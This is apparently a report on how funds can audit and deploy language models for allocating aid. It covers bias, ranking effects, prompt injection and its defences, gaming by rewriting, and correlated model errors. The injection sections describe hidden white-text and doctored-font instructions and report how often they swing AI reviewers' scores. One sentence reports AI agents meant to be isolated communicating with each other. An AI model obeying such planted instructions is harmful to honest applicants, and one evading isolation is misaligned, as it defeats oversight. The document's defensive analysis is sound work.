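*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how 14 models divide aid among people in need. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education and paired them with names that suggest a race and gender to make 600 requests. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several together, or divided $10,000 among them.

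The direction of the bias depended on the task. When the models rated people one at a time, they slightly favoured minorities, giving Black applicants 0.09 points more than white ones. When they compared people side by side, they ranked Asian applicants slightly lower than white ones. An audit that used only one of these formats would miss the other result, so a fund should test in the format it will use. Even a small average difference can move many people across the cut-off if the scores are close together.

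The models also behaved differently when the purpose of the test was obvious. When the stories were identical except for the names, most models split the money equally almost every time. When the stories differed too, as they do in real life, the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121, and the average gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102. Some of this increase may be chance, because awards vary more when the stories differ and the averages ignore the direction of each model's gap. Even so, equal shares in the obvious test are poor evidence of equal treatment elsewhere.

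The cause of a person's hardship affected how much they received far more than race or gender did. People whose trouble had an outside cause, such as being laid off, received $469 more on average than people who had made an unlucky choice, such as quitting to look for better work. People who had made an unlucky choice received $691 more than people whose trouble came from something stigmatised, such as heavy drinking. In this last group, those who said they were getting treatment received $795 more than those who did not.

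Surveys show that the public makes similar distinctions, although Lukk did not have people divide the same money for comparison. The fund's rules should determine whether the models copy the public. If the rules count only current need, the models' distinctions are a much larger error than the racial gap, and an audit of race and gender alone would miss them.

A fund should also compare how often the model refuses deserving applicants from each group in its own results. This is hard for small groups because a difference may be due to chance. The example fund refuses 10% of deserving applicants, so we would expect about five refusals in a group with 50 deserving members, but eight could easily occur by chance.

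### When ranking by need is the problem

A model can pass all these tests and produce results the fund did not intend, because the rule itself may be at fault. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) study agencies that rank categories of people by need and serve each category fully before moving to the next. They assume no bias within a category, but groups still get different results if more of one group's members fall in the top categories. The relative gap can become very large when there is little to share.

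Suppose the example fund has 10,000 urban and 10,000 rural applicants, and a model correctly identifies the 2,000 people in greatest need, of whom 1,500 are urban and 500 rural. If all the awards go to them, 15% of urban applicants succeed and 5% of rural ones. Urban applicants are then three times as likely to get money, even though the model has made no mistakes.

Moon and Guha compare this with fixed shares, where each category gets part of the budget. If the fund kept 30% of its awards for the 18,000 people in less need and distributed the awards within each category by lottery, about 13.3% of urban and 6.7% of rural applicants would succeed. Urban applicants would then be twice as likely to succeed as rural applicants, instead of three times as likely. However, 600 people in greatest need would lose their awards to people in less need.

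In the paper's example, from homeless shelters in a large North American city, the agency can house 5% of the people and puts families before single adults. Refugees are more often in families, so 5.5% of them get housing, against 4.4% of non-refugees. An official would see a gap of about one percentage point, but for non-refugees it means that refugees had a 26% better chance. Giving families 70% of the housing and single adults 30% cuts that advantage to 13%. Moon and Guha chose those shares arbitrarily, and the gap does not prove injustice, since families may well need housing more. But the agency should calculate such gaps at its actual budget and decide whether it can defend them, because improving the model's predictions will not settle that question.

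### Comparing the model with people

Human judges are inconsistent too, so the fund needs to know whether the model is better or worse than the people who would otherwise decide. The cleanest way to compare them is to give both the same files and then check their predictions against an outcome that neither could have known. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) did this with 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Models and people read the same anonymous summaries and predicted which projects would raise more.

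| Judge | Correlation with the final ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of three MBA-trained investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The GPT-5 models, apart from the smallest, were close behind Gemini. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, worse than Gemini's ranking alone. With only 30 projects, Gemini's lead over the best investor could be luck (*p* = 0.063), but its lead over the managers is much harder to attribute to luck.

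The comparison favored the models somewhat more than it appears to. GPT-5 wrote the summaries, and people may do better with the original pages and their pictures. Each manager also compared only three pairs of projects, so most pairs were judged by only one or two people, and the combined ranking gained little from the number of managers.

Csaszar and colleagues also calculated a measure that matters more to a fund, the money raised by each judge's top five projects as a share of what the best possible five raised. The managers' five captured 85%, as good as many of the models, while the best investor's five captured 50%. The managers' mistakes were mostly in the order of mediocre projects, which doesn't matter to someone who funds only the top few. A fund should therefore measure the quality of the applications above its cut-off as well as the whole ranking.

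A model's general reputation was a poor guide to its performance. The Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, came near the bottom despite strong results on standard benchmarks. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 new projects, the models' order changed considerably, with a correlation of 0.54 between the two rounds. A fund that tests twenty models and buys the winner should expect it to do somewhat worse afterwards, because the top score usually includes some luck. Retesting the winner on new applications gives a fairer estimate of its performance.

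Few grant-makers can copy this design exactly. A Kickstarter project's result is a sum of money, while the value of a research project or a community centre is open to argument. Researchers can also see what happened to every Kickstarter project, whereas a fund usually learns little about the applicants it refused. Some funders already choose by lottery among applications that pass a quality threshold, as Thelwall and colleagues note. These funders can have the model rank those applications before the draw and later check whether the winners it ranked highly did better than the other winners.

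## Applications written to manipulate the model

The tests so far used old applications, written mostly to persuade a committee. Once applicants know that a model reads their files, they have a reason to write for the model instead. Unlike a hospital scan, a grant application has an author who benefits from a high score and controls every word, font and picture in it.

An applicant can hide an instruction to the model where people will not see it, such as in white text on a white page, or put it in plain view, perhaps in a long appendix that a busy reviewer will skip. An applicant can also manipulate the model without any instruction, by shaping the content to whatever the model scores highly.

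Applicants can also mix these methods. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), a study of résumé screening, tests instructions to the model, invisible keywords, invented experience, and hidden text that contradicts the job's stated requirements so that the model judges the candidate by an easier standard. Invented experience is ordinary fraud, which an institution can fight by checking documents, but the other methods need different defences.

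### How prompt injection works

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text. When a fund asks it to score an application, the sequence contains the fund's instructions and criteria, followed by the application. The model is trained to follow instructions, but nothing in the sequence firmly separates the fund's sentences from the applicant's, so it may obey a sentence in the application as if the fund had written it. According to *ResumeShield* (2026), this weakness exists whenever an untrusted person's text reaches the channel through which the model takes instructions, whether or not the text is hidden.

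A hidden instruction has to be picked up by the software that extracts text from the file but stay invisible to anyone looking at the page. White or microscopic text often meets both conditions because a PDF stores its characters separately from their appearance. A doctored font is harder to notice because it can display a harmless copyright notice while the stored characters, which the model reads, spell out an instruction.

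### Two experiments on model-written reviews

The best evidence on how well such manipulation works comes from scientific publishing, where reviewers increasingly use models to assess papers. Two studies from September 2025 measured the effect.

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed the papers with no added text, with a short request for high scores, and with a short request for low ones. The table shows what share of some models' ratings were "borderline accept" or higher.

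| Reviewer | No added text | Request for high scores | Request for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Human reviewers | 43% | – | – |

Six of the ten models rated at least 85% of the papers acceptable without any attack, even though their instructions said that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter. Their ratings had little room to rise, so the requests for low scores are better evidence of how easily the added text controlled these models. The added text barely affected DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, but more than half of their ratings were numbers that do not exist on the conference's scale. A model that fails to follow a fund's instructions would be of little use to the fund, even if applicants could not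 manipulate it.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. The model's average score was 6.86 out of 10, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. A hidden general request for a positive review raised the model's average only to 7.21. But when the hidden text specifically demanded a perfect score, GPT-5-mini gave a 10 in 30% of cases, although it had never given one before. The older GPT-4o-mini did so in about 57%.

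The two results for GPT-5-mini are less contradictory than they look. Keuper counted papers that crossed a threshold, and a small rise in scores can move many papers past it. Keuper also put the request at the start of the message, before the paper, where the model could easily treat it as the user's own. Zhu and colleagues put theirs inside the PDF and gave the model reference papers to anchor its scores.

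Both studies found that models tend to favour acceptance. In Zhu and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini gave 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers a score that would have counted as acceptable. A fund that paid everyone above a fixed score would therefore overspend badly. Ranking applicants avoids that problem, but the scores bunch near the top, so one higher score can move an applicant past many others. Half of the ICLR papers received an 8 and none received more, so an author who obtained a 10 would have ranked above all the others.

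### Newer models and real cases

Some newer models resist much better. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, used a doctored font to hide one blunt instruction in 898 papers and gave the papers to 12 models. Of the papers it had first scored below 8, Gemini 3 Flash raised the scores of 76% and moved 71% to 8 or above. GPT-5.4 raised the scores of only 9.5% of the papers it had first scored below 8, and moved fewer than 2% to 8 or above. Some of GPT-5.4's increases may be ordinary variation between runs.

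Newer models are not always safer, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, was about as easy to fool as Gemini 2.5 Flash from the year before. Changing the instruction's wording also made a large difference on Gemini 3 Flash, so GPT-5.4's resistance to one crude sentence does not show that it would resist a patient attacker. A fund should test models with many different instructions and, if it plans to use several models, check whether the same instruction fools them all.

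People already try this outside the laboratory. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a July 2025 audit that found hidden instructions in 18 scientific preprints. In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a published paper for containing such instructions, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), in Tomorrow's Publisher, reports that the paper's authors confirmed inserting the text. Techdirt described a litigant without a lawyer who hid instructions in court filings and added more after being caught. Funders rarely publish the applications they receive, so outsiders would have trouble finding similar cases among them.

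The only large count of such applications comes from hiring. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés held by the recruitment company hireEZ and detected hidden text in about 1% of them. In more than 90% of those, the hidden text contained no instruction, only material such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Applicants were hiding such text by 2019, probably to fool keyword searches. The study did not measure whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job.

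At the same rates, the example fund would receive about 200 applications with hidden text, and 10 to 20 of them would contain an instruction. The true figures could be higher. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 résumés that both of their detection methods had cleared and found no hidden text, but that result is still compatible with hidden text in up to 3% of the other résumés they had cleared.

### Removing and disarming instructions

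The most direct defence is to give the model only what a person would see. Keuper found that tools which extract text from a PDF's source also extracted white and tiny text, while a tool that worked from a picture of the page did not. Working from a picture should also defeat a doctored font, since the model would then read the copyright notice shown on the page. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes reducing each grant application to its visible text and structure, and recording anything suspicious for auditors.

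Cleaning a file in this way does not remove an instruction in plain view. Bicakci also concedes that no cleaning step can cover every channel. Pictures are one such channel, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites a test in which changing only the figures altered the scores. Cleaning may also remove things that honest applicants include for good reason, such as image descriptions for blind readers.

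A fund can also compare the visible page with the extracted text to find applicants who hid text. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that do this. The cheaper one looks for tiny or camouflaged text and has a model check anything it finds. It costs about $0.0001 per résumé, and 86% of its alarms were correct. The other gives a model both the page images and the extracted text. It costs about $0.013 per résumé and was right 93% of the time. Running both on the example fund's 20,000 applications would cost about $270 if they were about as long as the résumés.

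General-purpose detectors did much worse on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. One found seven of the 100 and another found five. A third found 87, but only by flagging nearly every résumé. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Zhang and colleagues chose the 100 from cases their own detectors had found. But two of these general detectors look for commands, which a hidden list of skills doesn't contain.

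Another defence is to separate data from instructions. The fund can mark where the application begins and ends, and tell the model to treat everything in between as material to judge. This helps, but the model still reads the markers and the application as one sequence, so it may follow instructions in the application anyway. Training can make the separation more reliable. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write increasingly effective attacks and another to give the same review with and without them. The reviewing model became more resistant, even to attacks from other kinds of model, but training on examples cannot guarantee resistance to an attack unlike any of them.

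Some attacks will probably succeed, so the fund should also limit the damage they can do. A model that can only return a score, and that reads one application at a time, cannot leak emails as in Miyamura's demonstration or lower a rival's score. With these limits, a successful attacker would gain one undeserved award.

### Penalties, comparisons and human readers

An applicant has little to lose by hiding an instruction if there is no penalty. Li and colleagues report that ICLR's 2026 rules class hidden instructions as research misconduct. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that ICML, another large machine-learning conference, rejects papers that contain hidden instructions.

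Penalties deter only people who expect the fund to catch them, and they can punish innocent applicants. Many of the false alarms in Zhang and colleagues' study came from decorative text that matched the background colour or fragments of watermarks left by conversion software. At the rates they found, the cheaper detector would flag about 200 of the example fund's applications, nearly 30 of them from people who had done nothing wrong. A researcher seeking money to study prompt injection might also be flagged for quoting an instruction in the proposal. A person should therefore read the flagged passage and hear the applicant's explanation before the fund refuses anyone, especially if the money is for rent or food.

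To find out whether a suspect passage affected the result, the fund can score the application with and without it. Scores vary randomly between runs, so the fund has to score each version many times. If an application's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the fund needs about 32 runs of each version to reduce the margin of error to half a point. That is practical for a few suspect files, but testing all 20,000 would take 1.28 million runs. The fund also has to find the passage before it can test it. An unchanged score does not prove the applicant innocent, because they may have written an attack that failed.

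People can also read the winning applications before the fund pays anyone. At 20 minutes each, the 2,000 winners would take about 670 hours, a tenth of the time needed for all the applications. White text has no effect on a person who cannot see it, so a poor application with a perfect score should stand out, particularly if the reader does not know the score. If the fund removes a cheat, it can give the award to the next applicant in the ranking. Reading only some of the winners would save time but miss some of the attacks. Reading the winners also does little to help deserving applicants whom the model ranked low for other reasons.

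### Writing to the score

Most of these defences look for something that should not be in the file, either hidden text or a command to the model. An applicant can shape the content to suit the model without using these. Every word can be visible, relevant and even true, so there is nothing for a filter to remove and no separate passage to test. The applicant may not even have broken a rule.

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a paper's score from an AI reviewer can rise when only the framing changes. A model rewrote the framing of more than 500 unpublished papers, such as the abstract and discussion, but left the experiments, figures and results alone. A reviewing model scored each version, and the rewriting model used the criticism to revise the paper again, for up to eight rounds. Three-quarters of the papers gained at least one point out of 10,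 and the average gain was 1.21.

One reviewing model criticised a paper for using only two datasets. After a rewrite called them "complementary data regimes", the model repeated the phrase as a strength, and the paper's score rose from 3 to 6. A grant applicant with only two partners could try similar rewording. Changing how a paper presented its place in earlier research worked better than polishing its sentences.

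Some of the gain may be luck, because the procedure keeps whichever version scores best. But luck would not explain why rewrites tuned to one model also worked on another. Scores for papers with real gaps in their experiments levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5, so the substance still had some effect.

Simpler rewriting has weaker effects. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite 60 papers once each, at about 25 cents a paper, and scores rose by 0.45 points on average. In *Review Arcade* (2026), ten rounds of rewriting without major changes to the content raised scores for 36% of papers but lowered them for 22%.

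One could object that a clearer application deserves a higher score. *Review Arcade* leaves open whether its gains came from better papers or from gaming the reviewer. Baumann and colleagues reply that their rewrites added no experiments and mostly changed the style, and that some of the more substantial edits were interpretations the results did not support. Whether a fund should reward clear writing depends on what its score is supposed to measure. Clear writing may be a fair sign of a good researcher, but it is very weak evidence of whether a family needs help with rent.

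Rewriting is also cheap compared with the prize. Raising the chance of a $5,000 award by one percentage point is worth $50 on average, or 200 times the cost of Baumann and colleagues' rewrite. Applicants who do not know to rewrite will fall behind. If everyone rewrites, the advantage largely disappears and the scores may become less informative, because the rewritten papers in Baumann and colleagues' study resembled one another more than the originals did.

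To counter this kind of gaming, Bicakci mainly proposes keeping the model and the detailed scoring criteria secret, while letting auditors verify that the fund used the ones it had approved. Secrecy makes it harder for applicants to practice, but they can still test their applications on public models and hope the results carry over. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest applicants to know what the fund wants.

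A more promising approach is to rely less on the applicant's own account. An income record from the tax office or a direct call to a project's partner is much harder to improve by rewriting. Where the decision must depend on prose, the fund can at least estimate the damage in advance by having a model rewrite 200 old applications that fell just below the cut-off and counting how many would now win. At 25 cents each, the rewrites would cost $50, plus the cost of scoring them.

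## Using several models instead of one

A fund can have several models judge each application and combine their results by a vote or an average. If one model makes a mistake, the others should outvote or dilute it, and an applicant whose prompt injection works on one model still has to get past the rest. No single supplier can change every result by updating its product. These benefits depend on the models making different mistakes, but recent measurements suggest that they often make the same ones.

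### What independent errors would achieve

If three models are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and the majority decides, the decision is wrong 2.8% of the time. All three models are wrong in 0.1³ = 0.1% of cases, and exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%. If the models always err on the same cases, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single model. The example fund's model refuses 10% of the 2,000 deserving applicants, or 200 people. Adding two models of the same quality and deciding by majority would cut those refusals to 56 if the errors were independent, but the number would stay at 200 if all three models wrongly refused the same people.

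Most real models fall somewhere in between. Error correlation measures how far two models tend to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Arbuzov's formula for human reviewers who share a bias also applies to models. If the errors of *k* models each have variance *s*² and every pair has error correlation *r*, the error of their average score has variance

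*s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*).

With five models and *r* = 0.6, the bracket is 0.68, so the average is only as precise as one from 1/0.68, or about 1.5, independent models. With a hundred models and the same *r*, the average would be as precise as one from about 1.7 independent models.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same arithmetic to nine models from seven companies. The models classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the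 time.

The panel scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets it scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models to check product data for online shops, and that panel beat every individual member, even though its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

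Voting can also fail when one model has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a vote's accuracy cannot exceed the share of cases on which at least one model is right. Pairwise correlations do not reveal that share. Suppose three models each get two of four cases wrong. They might all fail on one case and each fail alone on a different one of the other three. Or each pair might fail together on a different case, leaving one case that all three get right. Every pair shares exactly one failure in both patterns, so the correlations are identical, but only the first pattern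 includes a case that every model gets wrong.

Chen found that all 67 models tested failed on 5.2% of the questions in a mathematics benchmark, while correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. That 5.2% is only 17 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen also tried picking the best of 15 models for each question instead of having them vote, and gained almost nothing. When GPT-5-mini made the choice, it always picked the model with the best overall record.

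### Which models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

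Models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies and architectures. A fund that buys the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore get less diversity than it expects. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

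Marking student work is much closer to scoring applications. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three pulled marks towards the middle. On average, they marked work almost 12 points higher than human markers did when the human mark was below 50, and almost 12 points lower when it was first-class. After the researchers allowed for the human mark, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.78. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent.

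Averaging could not remove a bias that all three models shared, and it did no better than the best single model at any of the universities. But the best model differed between universities, so averaging protected against picking the wrong one. This squeezing of marks does not by itself change the order of applicants, so it would affect a fund that only ranks them less than one that uses the score to set the size of each award.

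*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This probably overstates the difference. Spiro measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The human range also comes from separate research. Corsi and colleagues' correlations were above 0.9 before they adjusted for the human mark.

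Adding a different kind of software may not add much diversity. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text. When the decision model Jev was wrong but very confident, three language models also gave its wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Human raters had disagreed among themselves about most of Jev's confident errors, so some of these may be matters of opinion.

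Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system in which a decision model answers first and passes its uncertain cases to one of these language models. The system improved on the best single model by at most 2.7 percentage points, but on most test sets it could match the best language model for less than half the cost. This gives a fund a reason to use a cheap model to save money, but not to count that model as an independent check.

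### When every funder uses the same model

Shared errors matter between institutions as well as within one. In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make similar errors, so one flaw could affect them all. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even when it works as intended and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

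In an invented example, two foundations each fund one project, choosing in random order. Project A would do 10 units of good, B would do 5 and C would do none. The only possible mistake is to rank A last. Each foundation's own reviewers make this mistake 30% of the time, and a model available to both foundations makes it 10% of the time. The two groups of reviewers and the model err independently. The foundations fund A and B unless both rank A last, in which case they fund B and C.

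| | Average good per foundation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own reviewers | 7.05 | 14.1 |
| Only one uses the model | 7.85 with the model, 6.85 without | 14.7 |
| Both use the model | 7.00 | 14.0 |

Each foundation does better by using the model, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than when they started. Two separate teams of reviewers both overlook A 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), but a shared model overlooks A for both foundations 10% of the time. The total is best when one foundation uses the model and the other keeps its reviewers.

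Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, whoever chooses last must do better when their rival is less accurate. Only some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions.

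The losses in their numerical examples are small. In one, with two firms and three candidates, the shared algorithm reduced the total value of the hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that the loss does not seem severe. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that firms free to choose whether to share an algorithm can lose only a little, and that they can do very well by sharing an average of many independent estimates. Independent estimates are hard to find, though, because current models make similar errors.

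Even when average losses are small, a person whom every institution refuses can be seriously harmed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics, whose models score applicants on how they play short online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended against 4% every time, more than chance would predict.

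When the researchers simulated all applicants applying for every position, each one got a recommendation from at least one model. But an applicant would need to send 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Using different language models may not solve this. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, though some of them may have been poor candidates for that job.

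The same researchers also found benefits in monoculture. When every firm used one model, the applicants it ranked highest had more offers to choose from, and applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances under the shared model, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random, so people with time to apply everywhere had less of an advantage. These gains matter little to someone claiming a public benefit, because they usually have only one office to apply to.

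### Shared flaws or hard cases?

Models may also fail together because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, but adjusted for the difficulty of each question. The excess correlation shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs of models. The objection is somewhat more credible because Garg and Raghavan had each co-written one of the earlier studies.

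But Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model fails on the same kind of question, those questions look hard, and the shared flaw doesn't show up in the measurement. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost unrelated. The correlation emerged only after they added other companies' models for comparison. The measured amount of monoculture therefore depends on which baseline, models and questions the analyst chooses.

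Kohli used an outside measure of difficulty, which was how much the 100 people disagreed. On the main dataset, it explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved, or 14% with a finer measure. But people and models may find different things hard.

A fund can leave part of this dispute unresolved. If three models refuse the same deserving applicant, she loses $5,000 whether her case was hard or the models were too alike. The cause matters more when the fund chooses a remedy. A human reviewer can correct the models' mistakes in cases that people find easy. If people find the cases hard too, the fund probably needs better evidence, such as a tax record, more than another opinion.

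### Limits set by the data

A fund might also try to diversify by training several models on its own past decisions. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, examined how well this can work when all the models learn from one dataset. Some mistakes come from random choices made during training. If the training method is stable in a certain technical sense, repeating it with fresh random choices makes it exponentially rarer for every model to fail on the same person. But if a mistake comes from a gap in the data, retraining on the same data does not help.

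Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, such as people paid mainly in crops. A random set of 1,000 past cases has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group. If it includes nobody, every model trained on it may reject the next member who applies. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 cases, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every training method needs more data as the acceptable chance gets smaller. The proof matters less for a general language model that has learned about the group elsewhere, but the problem remains for any group that is rare in all the suppliers' data.

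Buterin made this complaint less formally in *AI With Us, Not Without Us* in March 2026. He said that everyone uses the same datasets and that even open-source models generally learn from other models' outputs, so there are perhaps "twenty of them that really are more like three of them". That is close to *SynthAVE*'s estimate for its 21 combinations.

It is also a problem for his own proposal of an open market in models. Such a market provides diversity only if entrants build models that make different errors, and blending models according to a jury's answers has the same limit. Running models separately does not guarantee independence either. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that AI agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another.

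### Disagreement as an alarm

Even a second model with similar errors can show people which files to read. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their error correlation is *r*, both are wrong in a share of cases equal to

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

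Suppose the example fund adds a second model that is as accurate as its first, with an error correlation of 0.36, the average in *SynthAVE*. About 85 of the 2,000 deserving applicants would be wrongly refused by both models, and about 73 of the other 18,000 would be wrongly approved by both. The models would disagree on about 480 applications, which reviewers could read in 160 hours at 20 minutes each. Those files would contain about 240 of the first model's 400 errors, compared with about ten in 480 files chosen at random. Comparing the models would not reveal the remaining errors, nearly 160 of them, among the 19,500 or so applications on which the models agreed.

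Choosing models from different families reduces this remainder less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights, using the models' internal activity to judge claims. Pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. In the example fund, the same drop in correlation would reduce the number of deserving applicants whom both models refuse from 85 to 67. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's rate of wrong refusals from 10% to 7% would reduce that number to 57.

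Agreement is weak evidence that a decision is correct. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Agreement between repeated runs of one model can be just as misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs gave the same answer to a difficult science question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may do better, but a fund should measure how often agreed answers are wrong before relying on agreement.

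*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) concludes that disagreement between models can be used to build a queue for human review, but agreement "cannot close a case". Differences in the models' reasons can also add cases to the queue. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), on moderating online content, compares the models' justifications as well as their conclusions. This was better at identifying items that divided human annotators than measuring only how much the models disagreed. If one model rejects a benefit claim because the income is too high and another because a form is missing, a person should look at the file even though both models reject the claim. The method still needs trials with human reviewers and with panels of genuinely different models.

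### Choosing the models and using their disagreements

The fund first needs several hundred applications that people have decided carefully without seeing any model's output. It should add extra cases near the cut-off and from small groups, and correct for these extras when calculating overall rates. It then runs each candidate model on the applications exactly as it would in a real round. It records wrong awards and wrong refusals separately, how strongly the errors of each pair of models correlate, and which cases every model gets wrong. Rates based on small counts are uncertain. For example, twelve joint failures among 300 deserving applicants would be consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 7%.

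It is sensible to start with the most accurate model and add the one that corrects the most of its errors while introducing few new ones. Low correlation between the models' errors is a poor guide on its own, because random guessing also produces it. Giving the models different evidence may help more than changing supplier. For example, one model could read the applicant's essay while another sees only official records. The fund should then test on new cases whether the panel's vote is more accurate than its best model. If it isn't, the fund can let the best model decide and use the others only to flag possible errors.

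During the round, people review the cases on which the models disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree. Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The fund asks each model, in separate requests, whether a household's income is below the limit and whether it is at or above the limit. A model that answers yes to both has one answer wrong, and if two models do so for the same household, they share an error. The check misses errors when a model's two answers are consistent with each other but both wrong. In the researchers' illustration, it catches six of ten shared errors.

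The fund should repeat these measurements whenever a supplier updates a model. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that as models become more accurate, their remaining errors become more alike, so updates that improve the models can also make agreement between them less informative.

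## Having a person review each decision

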